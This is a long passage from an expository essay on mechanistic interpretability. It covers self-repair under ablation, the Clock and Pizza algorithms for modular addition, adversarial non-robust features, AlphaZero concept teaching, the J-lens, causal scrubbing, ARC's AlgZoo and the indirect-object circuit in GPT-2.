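In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair across the full range of text that models had trained on, instead of on one narrow task. They ablated individual attention heads in models from several families and of several sizes. They found self-repair throughout, but the later parts of the model usually restored only some of the head's effect. The amount restored varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes the later parts overcorrected.

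They identified two mechanisms behind it. One is LayerNorm, a step near the end of the model that rescales the activations to a roughly fixed size. Suppose the activations add up to an arrow with a component of 4 toward the right answer and 3 in a perpendicular direction. Its length is 5, so after rescaling to length 1, its component toward the right answer is 4/5 = 0.8. Now suppose one head supplied 3 of the 4 units. Without that head, the arrow has components of 1 and 3 and a length of about 3.16. Dividing by 5 would reduce the component toward the right answer to 0.2, but LayerNorm divides by 3.16, which gives 0.32 and makes up for about a fifth of the loss.

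The other mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, involves small sets of neurons. If some neurons normally cancel part of a head's contribution, they cancel less once the head is removed, so the total falls by less than that contribution.

Self-repair makes single ablations hard to interpret, because when the output barely changes, the ablated part may have been unimportant or other parts may have taken over its role. Self-repair also supports the premise that a part's role depends on context. But both mechanisms consist of interactions between parts, and the rescaling follows directly from the formula for LayerNorm. Ablation also puts a network into a state it would not normally reach, so later parts may behave differently than they do on ordinary text.

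Changing the context without damaging the network also provides some evidence. AI Frontiers cites 2023 work in which DeepMind researchers spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They found a group of components that seemed to be responsible for the task. These components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format, so other components must also have been involved.

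The essay also reports that models often keep most of their overall behaviour even when researchers remove entire layers. It presents this as a strong argument for studying patterns over many neurons, on the grounds that single components offer much less insight than the way they are organised. It gives no figures for how much behaviour survives and doesn't specify the tasks.

Their inference is also doubtful because removing a layer changes the organisation as well as the components. In a typical language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input. If a layer makes only small corrections, or if other layers make similar ones, removing it can do little harm. That would explain the observation even if components are informative. A model that behaves the same overall may also still behave differently in rare cases.

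Many parts of a network do change their role, in the sense that their effect on the output depends on the context, as the effect of x₁ does in the "exactly one" network. But a neuron's rule for turning inputs into an activation doesn't change after training. If a neuron's effect differs between two texts, its inputs or the activity of other parts must also differ, and researchers can look for that difference. Whether they can describe it in a usable form depends on how regular the interactions are.

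### Many interactions or irregular ones?

Interactions quickly become too numerous to list. 100 parts form 4,950 pairs and more than 10³⁰ possible groups. But one simple description can still cover a large number of interactions. For example, a network with 100 inputs might output 1 if an odd number of them are on, and 0 otherwise. That rule describes the whole function, even though flipping any input always changes the output, and the direction of the change depends on all the other inputs.

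By contrast, a table with 20 on-off inputs has 1,048,576 rows, and if someone fills in every output by tossing a coin, almost certainly no description will be much shorter than the table itself. The sceptics' argument works here, although there are only a fifth as many inputs. Irregularity is what makes a function impossible to describe briefly. It is hard to judge by looking at weights or firings, because a regular function can look like a jumble until someone finds the right way to describe it.

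### Addition on a circle

The best example of this is a network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Sums modulo 113 start again from zero at 113, much as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network was a small transformer, the type used in language models, with one layer and 512 neurons. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually added the rest with nearly perfect accuracy.

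No one told the network how to add, and it didn't learn to carry digits. It places each number on several circles, much as Mistral 7B reportedly does with the days of the week on one. On a circle with frequency k, the number a is at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. To add two angles, the network combines their cosines and sines by means of two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

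sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The α's are fixed weights. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, which is when c is the right answer.

One circle, with a single frequency, would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than the closest wrong answer (1 versus 0.998). The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6, because answers that are close on one circle are far apart on others.

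Nanda and colleagues found several kinds of evidence for this account. The activations rose and fell periodically as the input numbers increased, as expected if they depend on angles. The weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores consisted almost entirely of two directions for each of the five frequencies, a cosine and a sine. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation.

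They then intervened on the network:

- When they replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the values from their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change.
- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse.
- Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.
- When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

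A few lines of trigonometry describe the interactions in this network closely enough to replace much of it, even though it has many of the features that sceptics emphasise. Its knowledge is distributed, since each frequency involves dozens of neurons and each answer involves all five frequencies. A list of the inputs that make each neuron fire would be long and puzzling. The interactions are essential, because the trigonometric identities multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b.

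The network's ability also seemed to emerge suddenly. It memorised its training pairs early on, but did badly on new pairs for thousands of rounds of training before quickly becoming almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could measure how well earlier versions did with only those frequencies. They found that the circular mechanism grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 rounds, mostly before the jump. The jump came as training removed what was left of the memorised answers. In this case, the network's parts had developed gradually even though its ability appeared suddenly. Nanda and colleagues still couldn't have predicted when the jump would happen.

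The account isn't quite complete. The formula captures 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and its answers are slightly better than the network's own. So the remaining 5% doesn't help with addition, but predicting the network's exact scores would still require it. The researchers also did much of the analysis by hand, on a task whose mathematics they already knew.

### The same task, another algorithm

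Other networks learn to add in a different way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares transformers trained to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the Clock. A transformer with its attention fixed to give every token equal weight used a new algorithm, which the paper calls the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm also starts by placing the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. It's as if each answer had a pair of opposite pizza slices. The score for an answer becomes:

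score(c) = |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The new first factor measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. If the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, the factor is zero and the network can't identify which slice the midpoint is in. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

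We can tell the two algorithms apart because only the Pizza's scores depend on the difference between a and b. When Zhong and colleagues limited the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. With one circle, the network gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, and its mistakes occurred at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts.

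A short account of one network may therefore be wrong about another that gives the same answers, a familiar consequence of multiple realisability. Each network may still be possible to describe, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks (2025)* even argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level.

Zhong and colleagues also didn't explain the middle step of the Pizza, in which the neurons turn midpoints into the right quantities. They checked the output for every possible input, which confirmed that the neurons do this but didn't show how. *Modular addition without black-boxes (2024)* describes the neurons as carrying out numerical integration, which means estimating the area under a curve by adding up many small pieces.

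A less noticed result from Zhong and colleagues gives the sceptics more support. Most of the networks trained for their main comparison fitted neither account. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a complicated three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of these networks to future work, so the networks might follow other simple rules or none. Even for an easy task with a known solution, the successful explanations cover only some of the networks that solve it.

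Other kinds of arithmetic are even harder to analyze. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers (2024)* studies several modular operations and notes that exact circuit analysis would be difficult for many of them, because not every operation has a known formula for the network to match. It instead measures general signs of structure, such as whether a few frequencies dominate the weights.

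Researchers can therefore describe the interactions in at least some networks with distributed concepts, but nobody has established whether those in large language models are too many and too irregular to describe. The successful case was much easier because modular addition has a simple rule, which the researchers could recognise. AI Frontiers quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. That is a good reason to doubt that a few lines of mathematics will ever describe how a network recognises pedestrians. It is weaker evidence that the network's interactions have no structure, because a description with thousands of regular parts would also have been too long for programmers to write by hand. A single model may also contain both regular and irregular interactions,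 so that researchers can describe how it adds numbers but not how it judges whether a joke is funny.

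## Do networks use concepts that people cannot describe?

To describe how a network's parts interact, people need words for what the parts detect. In experiments, image classifiers used patterns people can't see, and a chess program's network contained ideas that seem to have been new to grandmasters. People may still be able to describe these concepts, because they can learn concepts they have never needed before.

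### Four obstacles to a description

For several reasons, a concept may lack a description that a person can understand and use.

People may not yet have a word for a concept that a network uses. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben calls something a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that definition, "smartphone" wasn't a human concept a hundred years ago. This obstacle is the easiest to remove, since people can invent a word once they have noticed the concept.

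Or the description may be very long. "Places in this city where parking is legal right now" is a clear concept, and a driver can understand each rule behind it, but the rules together might fill a book.

A concept may also be a list of unrelated cases, like the cat faces, cat legs and car fronts that activate one neuron in InceptionV1. The list is short, but it doesn't help predict what else might activate the neuron. If superposition is the cause, researchers need to look for better units to study, such as directions, instead of trying to describe the neuron better.

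Finally, a detector may track a step in the computation, such as the midpoint in the Pizza algorithm for addition, rather than a property of the input. "The midpoint" is a short and exact description, but only someone who knows the algorithm would understand it. A concept that looks like an arbitrary list of inputs may therefore turn out to be a sensible step in the computation, so failing to find a description is weak evidence that none exists.

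### Image patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a network give a wrong answer. In a well-known case, a faint layer of noise made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, although the picture looked the same to people. Researchers had tended to treat such mistakes as aberrations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the alterations change patterns that people don't notice but that do indicate what is in a picture.

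They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. Let y be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and shift f so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning f tends to be higher for cats. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an adversary changes every image, within a small limit, to lower y × f(x) as much as possible. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

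A made-up example shows how a pattern can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose images have 10,000 pixels, and cat pictures contain a fixed pattern that makes each pixel 0.03 units lighter or darker than average, while dog pictures contain the reverse pattern. If each pixel also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, a single pixel gives the right answer about 51% of the time. But a network can add up the evidence from all 10,000. For a cat, the total averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An adversary who shifts every pixel by 0.06 against the pattern changes that average from 300 to −300.

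To find out whether real pictures contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels were unrelated to what people could see in the pictures. For each picture, they picked a class at random and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labeled the picture with that class, so a picture that looked like a dog to people might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

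In a second version, they replaced each class label with another fixed one, so all the dogs might be labeled "cats". The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test pictures from two collections. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
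| Altered pictures, each class given another class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing, because a network that learned visible shapes from those pictures would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. In the random version, the alterations might have added a little visible evidence for the new labels, and Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh did find a small effect of this kind. This objection is much weaker for the fixed version, where the visible content strongly indicates the wrong class.

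They concluded that as long as networks rely on these patterns, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This is a serious problem for explanations that mention only ears and tails. But people can describe some things well without seeing them, such as ultraviolet light. If the lighter and darker pixels in the made-up example form a chequerboard, one sentence can describe the pattern, whereas a random arrangement would take a list of 10,000 entries. The experiment shows that networks can use invisible patterns, but it doesn't show how long a description of those patterns would be.

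Some of the patterns may be closer to human concepts than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are. It argues that if they are as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

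An adversarial example also doesn't prove that a hidden concept is behind it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed that both kinds could exist.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a trained network, which suggests moves and rates positions, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the network for chess knowledge that people don't have, then tried to teach it to them.

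They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines its search had considered. They then looked for a direction in the activations, using as few neurons as possible, along which the chosen line scored higher at each step. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept, a reason for a whole plan and not just for one move.

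Many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Can another player learn it?** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on new ones. For this student, they needed a version that rarely chose the same moves as the final one. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Is it new to people?** They checked whether they could rebuild the direction more accurately from positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

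Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They saw AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards, a rise from 25% to 47%. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

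The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts and fell for two, and each change was a whole number of puzzles. With that average gain, the standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.3. The improvement is still unlikely to be luck, but it is less certain than the published figure implies.

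The study also does not prove that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts, because it had no comparison group that saw AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think players of this strength are less susceptible. They call the result a proof of concept because so few people took part.

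The grandmasters learned the concepts only from examples, without names or descriptions. The researchers found the concepts difficult to label without oversimplifying. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

The individual plans were easier to explain. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, then retreats the bishop. A few moves later it gives up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. If Black hadn't moved that pawn, the sacrifice would lose the game. People can follow this plan, but it isn't obvious what it has in common with the others that the same direction picks out.

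If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, people can learn to use a concept without being able to define it, as children can tell cats from dogs before they can explain the difference. That would help someone who wants to play like AlphaZero, but it would be less useful for writing an explanation that others can check. The study can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because it kept only those that another network had learned from examples. Its method also looks for single directions, so it would miss a concept with a more complicated form.

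### The same answers from different concepts

Freiesleben criticises a common argument that networks must have learned the same concepts as people. The argument is that networks can now do things that once only people could do, such as recognising objects, and people use concepts to do them.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because several kinds of features can lead to the same answer. A network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes could use their shapes, which define them. It could use pleats and shoelaces, which people also use as clues, or a texture typical of sweaters, which people mostly ignore. It could also use the background, if the sweaters in its training pictures lay on one kind of floor.

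Freiesleben thinks networks use a mixture of these. Engineers often take a network trained for one task and adapt it to another with little new data, which wouldn't work if the network had learned only accidents of the first data set. There is also evidence that some of the features are human concepts. Researchers can fit a linear probe for a concept, then move the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the network's answer changes. This method has shown that a classifier used the colours red, yellow and blue to recognise fire engines. However, the probe's label can be wrong. If all the orange objects in the pictures are basketballs, a direction labelled "basketball" may stand for orange.

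On the other side, Freiesleben cites the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. He speculates that people probably use only a small share of the concepts that are useful for making predictions. That may be right, but people could describe many of the unused ones if they had a reason to, as a textile expert could describe the texture of a sweater.

He would accept that part of a network represents a concept if that part is active when the concept is present, and if removing or changing it eliminates or alters the concept's role in the network's predictions. People can test both conditions even for a concept without a name, as long as they can collect examples of it.

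The philosopher Florian Boge doubts that networks have concepts at all. According to Freiesleben's summary of his 2023 argument, networks develop "functional concept proxies", which function like a concept in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. For example, an image classifier might use a pattern to label photographs of dogs. If nothing connects this pattern to barking, puppies or vets, then calling it the concept "dog" overstates what the network has learned.

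How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to predict how the network labels ordinary photographs can treat the proxy as the concept. But in unfamiliar situations, someone who relies on the everyday meaning of "dog" may expect inferences that the network can't make, because the proxy can have less content than the word. Boge also thinks that networks may develop proxies for real scientific concepts that people haven't discovered and may not be able to grasp.

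### Reasons to expect shared concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. It allows those algorithms to use unfamiliar concepts, as long as people could learn them. The grandmasters' results fit this conjecture. The invisible image patterns are harder to reconcile with it, but Ilyas and colleagues didn't test whether people could learn them.

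The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect more overlap between human and network concepts. It holds that the world's structure makes certain concepts useful, so very different learners should arrive at many of the same ones. For example, a container of gas has far too many molecules to track, but a few numbers, such as temperature, sum up almost everything about them that affects a thermometer on the wall. Any system that has to predict the thermometer's reading, whether a brain or a network, has good reason to represent temperature and ignore the details of individual molecules.

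Research on AlphaZero also supports this side. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's activations, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. This is better evidence than similar findings in language models, which can learn human concepts from their training text. But this kind of search starts from human concepts, so it can't show how many others the network uses.

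Different networks also develop similar features. For instance, the early layers of trained image networks often closely resemble the edge detectors that engineers used to design by hand. But networks may also share features that people don't use. Adversarial examples made for one network often cause errors in others, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to shared non-robust features.

To test this, they trained five types of network on the mislabelled pictures made with one network, a ResNet-50. The types that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. The networks had apparently converged on patterns that people don't see. So the data may favour certain concepts, as the hypothesis would suggest, but these may not be the concepts that people use. Networks with different designs can also learn different concepts, as in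 the networks that learned to add by the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

### Putting activations into words

If networks share many of our concepts, we should be able to translate their activations into ordinary language. Automated descriptions of single neurons were an early attempt. Activation oracles, which researchers introduced in 2025, are more flexible. An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in plain language. Researchers train it on activations for which they know the right answers. They might then give it the activations that another model produced while processing an email and ask whether that model treated the email as a joke.

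The oracle is a language model, so it can produce a fluent answer even when the activations don't contain the answer. It might also work out from the activations what the email was about and then guess the rest. Researchers can look for these errors by asking the same question with activations from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, it didn't come from the activations. They can also train a model to hide a fact and see whether the oracle finds that fact when no text mentions it. The strictest check is to change the activations in line with the oracle's answer and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

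Even an oracle that passes these checks has to answer in existing words. If a concept has no name, the oracle may name the closest familiar concept instead, and that answer will look just like an accurate one. Success on familiar concepts is therefore little evidence of how many unfamiliar ones the network uses.

### What a language model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which of a model's internal states it can itself put into words. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a tiny change to the activations in one layer would affect the last layer, at the same token and every later one, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

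Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

Here hₗ is the running total of the layers' outputs at layer l, and h_final is the same total at the last layer. Multiplying hₗ by Jₗ and then applying the steps the model normally uses to choose its next token gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations would tend to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. Averaging matters because a pattern might lead to "soccer" in one odd context without generally having anything to do with soccer.

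In one example, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the text. An older tool, the tuned lens, is more likely to skip such steps and show the final output, because it is trained to match that output.

To check whether the lens readings reflected causes of the model's answers, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer". They then measured how far the activations pointed along the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model now answered "Rugby". In another test, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to the activations for the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. It named the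 right word in most trials, which the researchers could check because they had chosen the word.

The lens picks its directions by their effect on words, so these results are less surprising than they look. In a more informative test, the researchers split the activation pattern for a concept into two parts, one made of up to 16 lens directions and the other of everything else. The first part held only about 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance, so it was roughly a quarter as long as the whole. When they swapped this part for another concept's, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the rest instead, scaled to the same size, the new concept reached the top five in only 5%.

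The J-space is the set of states that can be formed by combining a few lens directions. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations. Anthropic reports that when researchers kept Claude from using the J-space, the model still spoke fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex abilities. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a small reproduction of the method on an open model.

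The other 90% of the variance may include concepts that people can describe, because the J-space is limited to what the model is ready to output, and the basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Variance is also a poor measure of how many concepts a set of activations contains, since a few strong signals could account for a large part of it.

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows the difference between what a model can report and what a person can describe. They gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to predict the word, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the lens's top readings. When they asked for the word's part of speech, the term appeared at three places in the same passage. The model used the property both times, but the property's name entered the J-space only with the second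 question. People have had a word for adjectives for centuries, so a concept can be missing from the J-space and still be easy to describe.

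## How much of a network's behaviour do present explanations account for?

Researchers have explained a few tiny networks almost completely. In large language models, they can explain parts of single predictions on selected prompts, but nobody has come close to explaining a whole model. The share of behaviour explained is hard to give as one number because studies test their explanations in different ways, and some tests are much easier to pass than others.

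### How to test an explanation

Researchers most often test an explanation's faithfulness by ablating everything outside the circuit it describes and checking whether the network can still do the task. They usually freeze each ablated part at its average activation instead of at zero, because later parts may rely on that average. The test is harder when they average over all kinds of text, because this removes much more information than averaging over sentences with the same grammar, which preserves the information about grammar and removes only what varies, such as the names.

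Ablation shows which parts of a network matter, but it doesn't test claims about what those parts do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter test, which turns an explanation into a set of activation swaps that should make no difference if the explanation is correct. Suppose someone claims that a neuron records only whether a piece of text in a program opened with a single or a double quotation mark. Then, when the mark is double, replacing the neuron's activation with one from any other program with a double quotation mark should work just as well. If the neuron also carries something else the network needs, such as the length of the text, the swap will insert the wrong length and the predictions will get worse. Parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant can take their activations from any input. Redwood Research tried this on a small language model that continues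 repeated sequences and on a network that checks whether parentheses balance.

For dictionaries of features, researchers replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They often report the result as a share of the loss (the penalty for poor predictions):

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_explained) / (L_ablated − L_original)

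L_original is the loss of the untouched model, L_explained is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_ablated is the loss when the layer's activations are wiped out. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the score is (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2.0), or 95%. Wiping out a layer is so damaging that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Even with a score of 95%, the increase in loss from 2.0 to 2.4 could cancel out most of what the model learned late in its training.

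### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The ones that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the numbers one at a time and update their neurons after each:

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Whₜ + vxₜ)

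Here xₜ is the next number, hₜ is the list of current activations, and W and v contain weights. After the last number, another set of weights turns the activations into a score for each position.

Under ARC's unusual standard for explanations, someone who understands why a network is accurate should be able to work out its accuracy from the weights, without running it on examples.

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the task is just to find the smaller one. ARC wrote a perfect solution by hand, in which the two neurons end with the values ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). Only the neuron for the larger number fires, and it raises the score of the other position.

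The trained network does almost the same. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the network is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ would have to be equal for a perfect answer, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate from examples would have taken tens of thousands of them.

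ARC also has a test for full understanding, called surprise accounting, which adds up the surprise of each fact about the weights that has to be looked up because it can't be derived. A fact that had a 50% chance of being true adds one bit, and one that had a 25% chance adds two. For this network, ARC checked ten signs and four sizes (14 bits), compared a₀ with a₁ in four regions (4 bits) and found them nearly equal in two (22 bits). The explanation is complete if the total, about 40 bits, is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC thinks the explanation plausibly meets this condition.

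| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version | Does ARC fully understand the trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

Checking every region works only for very small networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the 432-parameter network, ARC therefore looked for neurons with recognisable roles. The activations of two neurons sum to M, the largest number so far (or zero if no positive number has appeared). When a new number x arrives, one neuron's activation becomes the old M and the other's becomes ReLU(x − M), the amount, if any, by which x exceeds the old M. ARC also found three neurons that track the largest number with one of the inputs left out.

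Most of the other 11 neurons have too many strong connections for this approach. ARC extended the idea to a handmade network with 22 neurons, but couldn't match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to the handmade one or turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the accuracy. Readers online have described more of the network, including a spiral path that its activations follow over time. These descriptions still don't provide an estimate of the accuracy, and ARC would consider an estimate as efficient as testing on random examples a major breakthrough.

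Someone could understand a network well enough to repair it without meeting this demanding standard. But the failure is striking, because researchers can read all 432 weights and state the task in one sentence.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports progress on a different kind of network, with plain layers of many neurons each. Its method tracks how the weights change the distribution of the inputs from layer to layer. For the same amount of computation, this estimates the average loss better than random examples do. However, the weights in these networks are random, so there is no learned mechanism to explain. The paper conjectures that something similar is possible for any network, given enough information about its training. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

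### Mary, John and a drink

The best-known circuit in a language model is described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. One such sentence begins with Mary and John going to a store and breaks off at "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule for finding it is to list the names so far, cross out any that appear twice and say the one that is left.

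Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads seem to carry out this rule. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use this to stop a third group from attending to "John", so the third group copies the remaining name to the output. Some heads make the right answer less likely, possibly to keep the model from being too confident, and backup heads take over if the copying heads are missing.

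Wang and colleagues tested the circuit on sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured how far the model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one. The full model's average gap was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. When they froze everything but the circuit's heads at its average value, the gap was 3.10, or 87% of the original, which makes the right name about 22 times as likely. They took the averages over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names, so the frozen heads still supplied information about grammar.

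The 87% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a much less complete circuit scored at least as well. Wang and colleagues built a simplified version without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer, and this version's gap was within 0.1 of the full model's. So they added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. If the circuit contained everything relevant, both should have got worse by the same amount.

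The full circuit passed when the researchers removed heads at random or one functional group at a time, while the simplified circuit clearly failed. But when they searched for the most revealing set of heads to remove, the two gaps differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the whole effect they were trying to explain. They couldn't interpret most of the sets the search found.

The account also leaves out the layers of neurons. Removing all the neuron layers after the first makes the model fail the task, and Wang and colleagues didn't investigate why.

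Even so, the explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the example, and in such sentences the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead caused almost no errors. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that their account doesn't explain how some heads behaved on the new sentences.

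Later work suggests that published circuits also contain parts they don't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests to six of these circuits and found that, in two of them, removing 20% of the connections hardly changed how well the circuit imitated the model.

### Models built to be readable

Researchers can train a model to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling an existing one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

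They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average over the whole training text, which is a harder test than the one Wang and colleagues used. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

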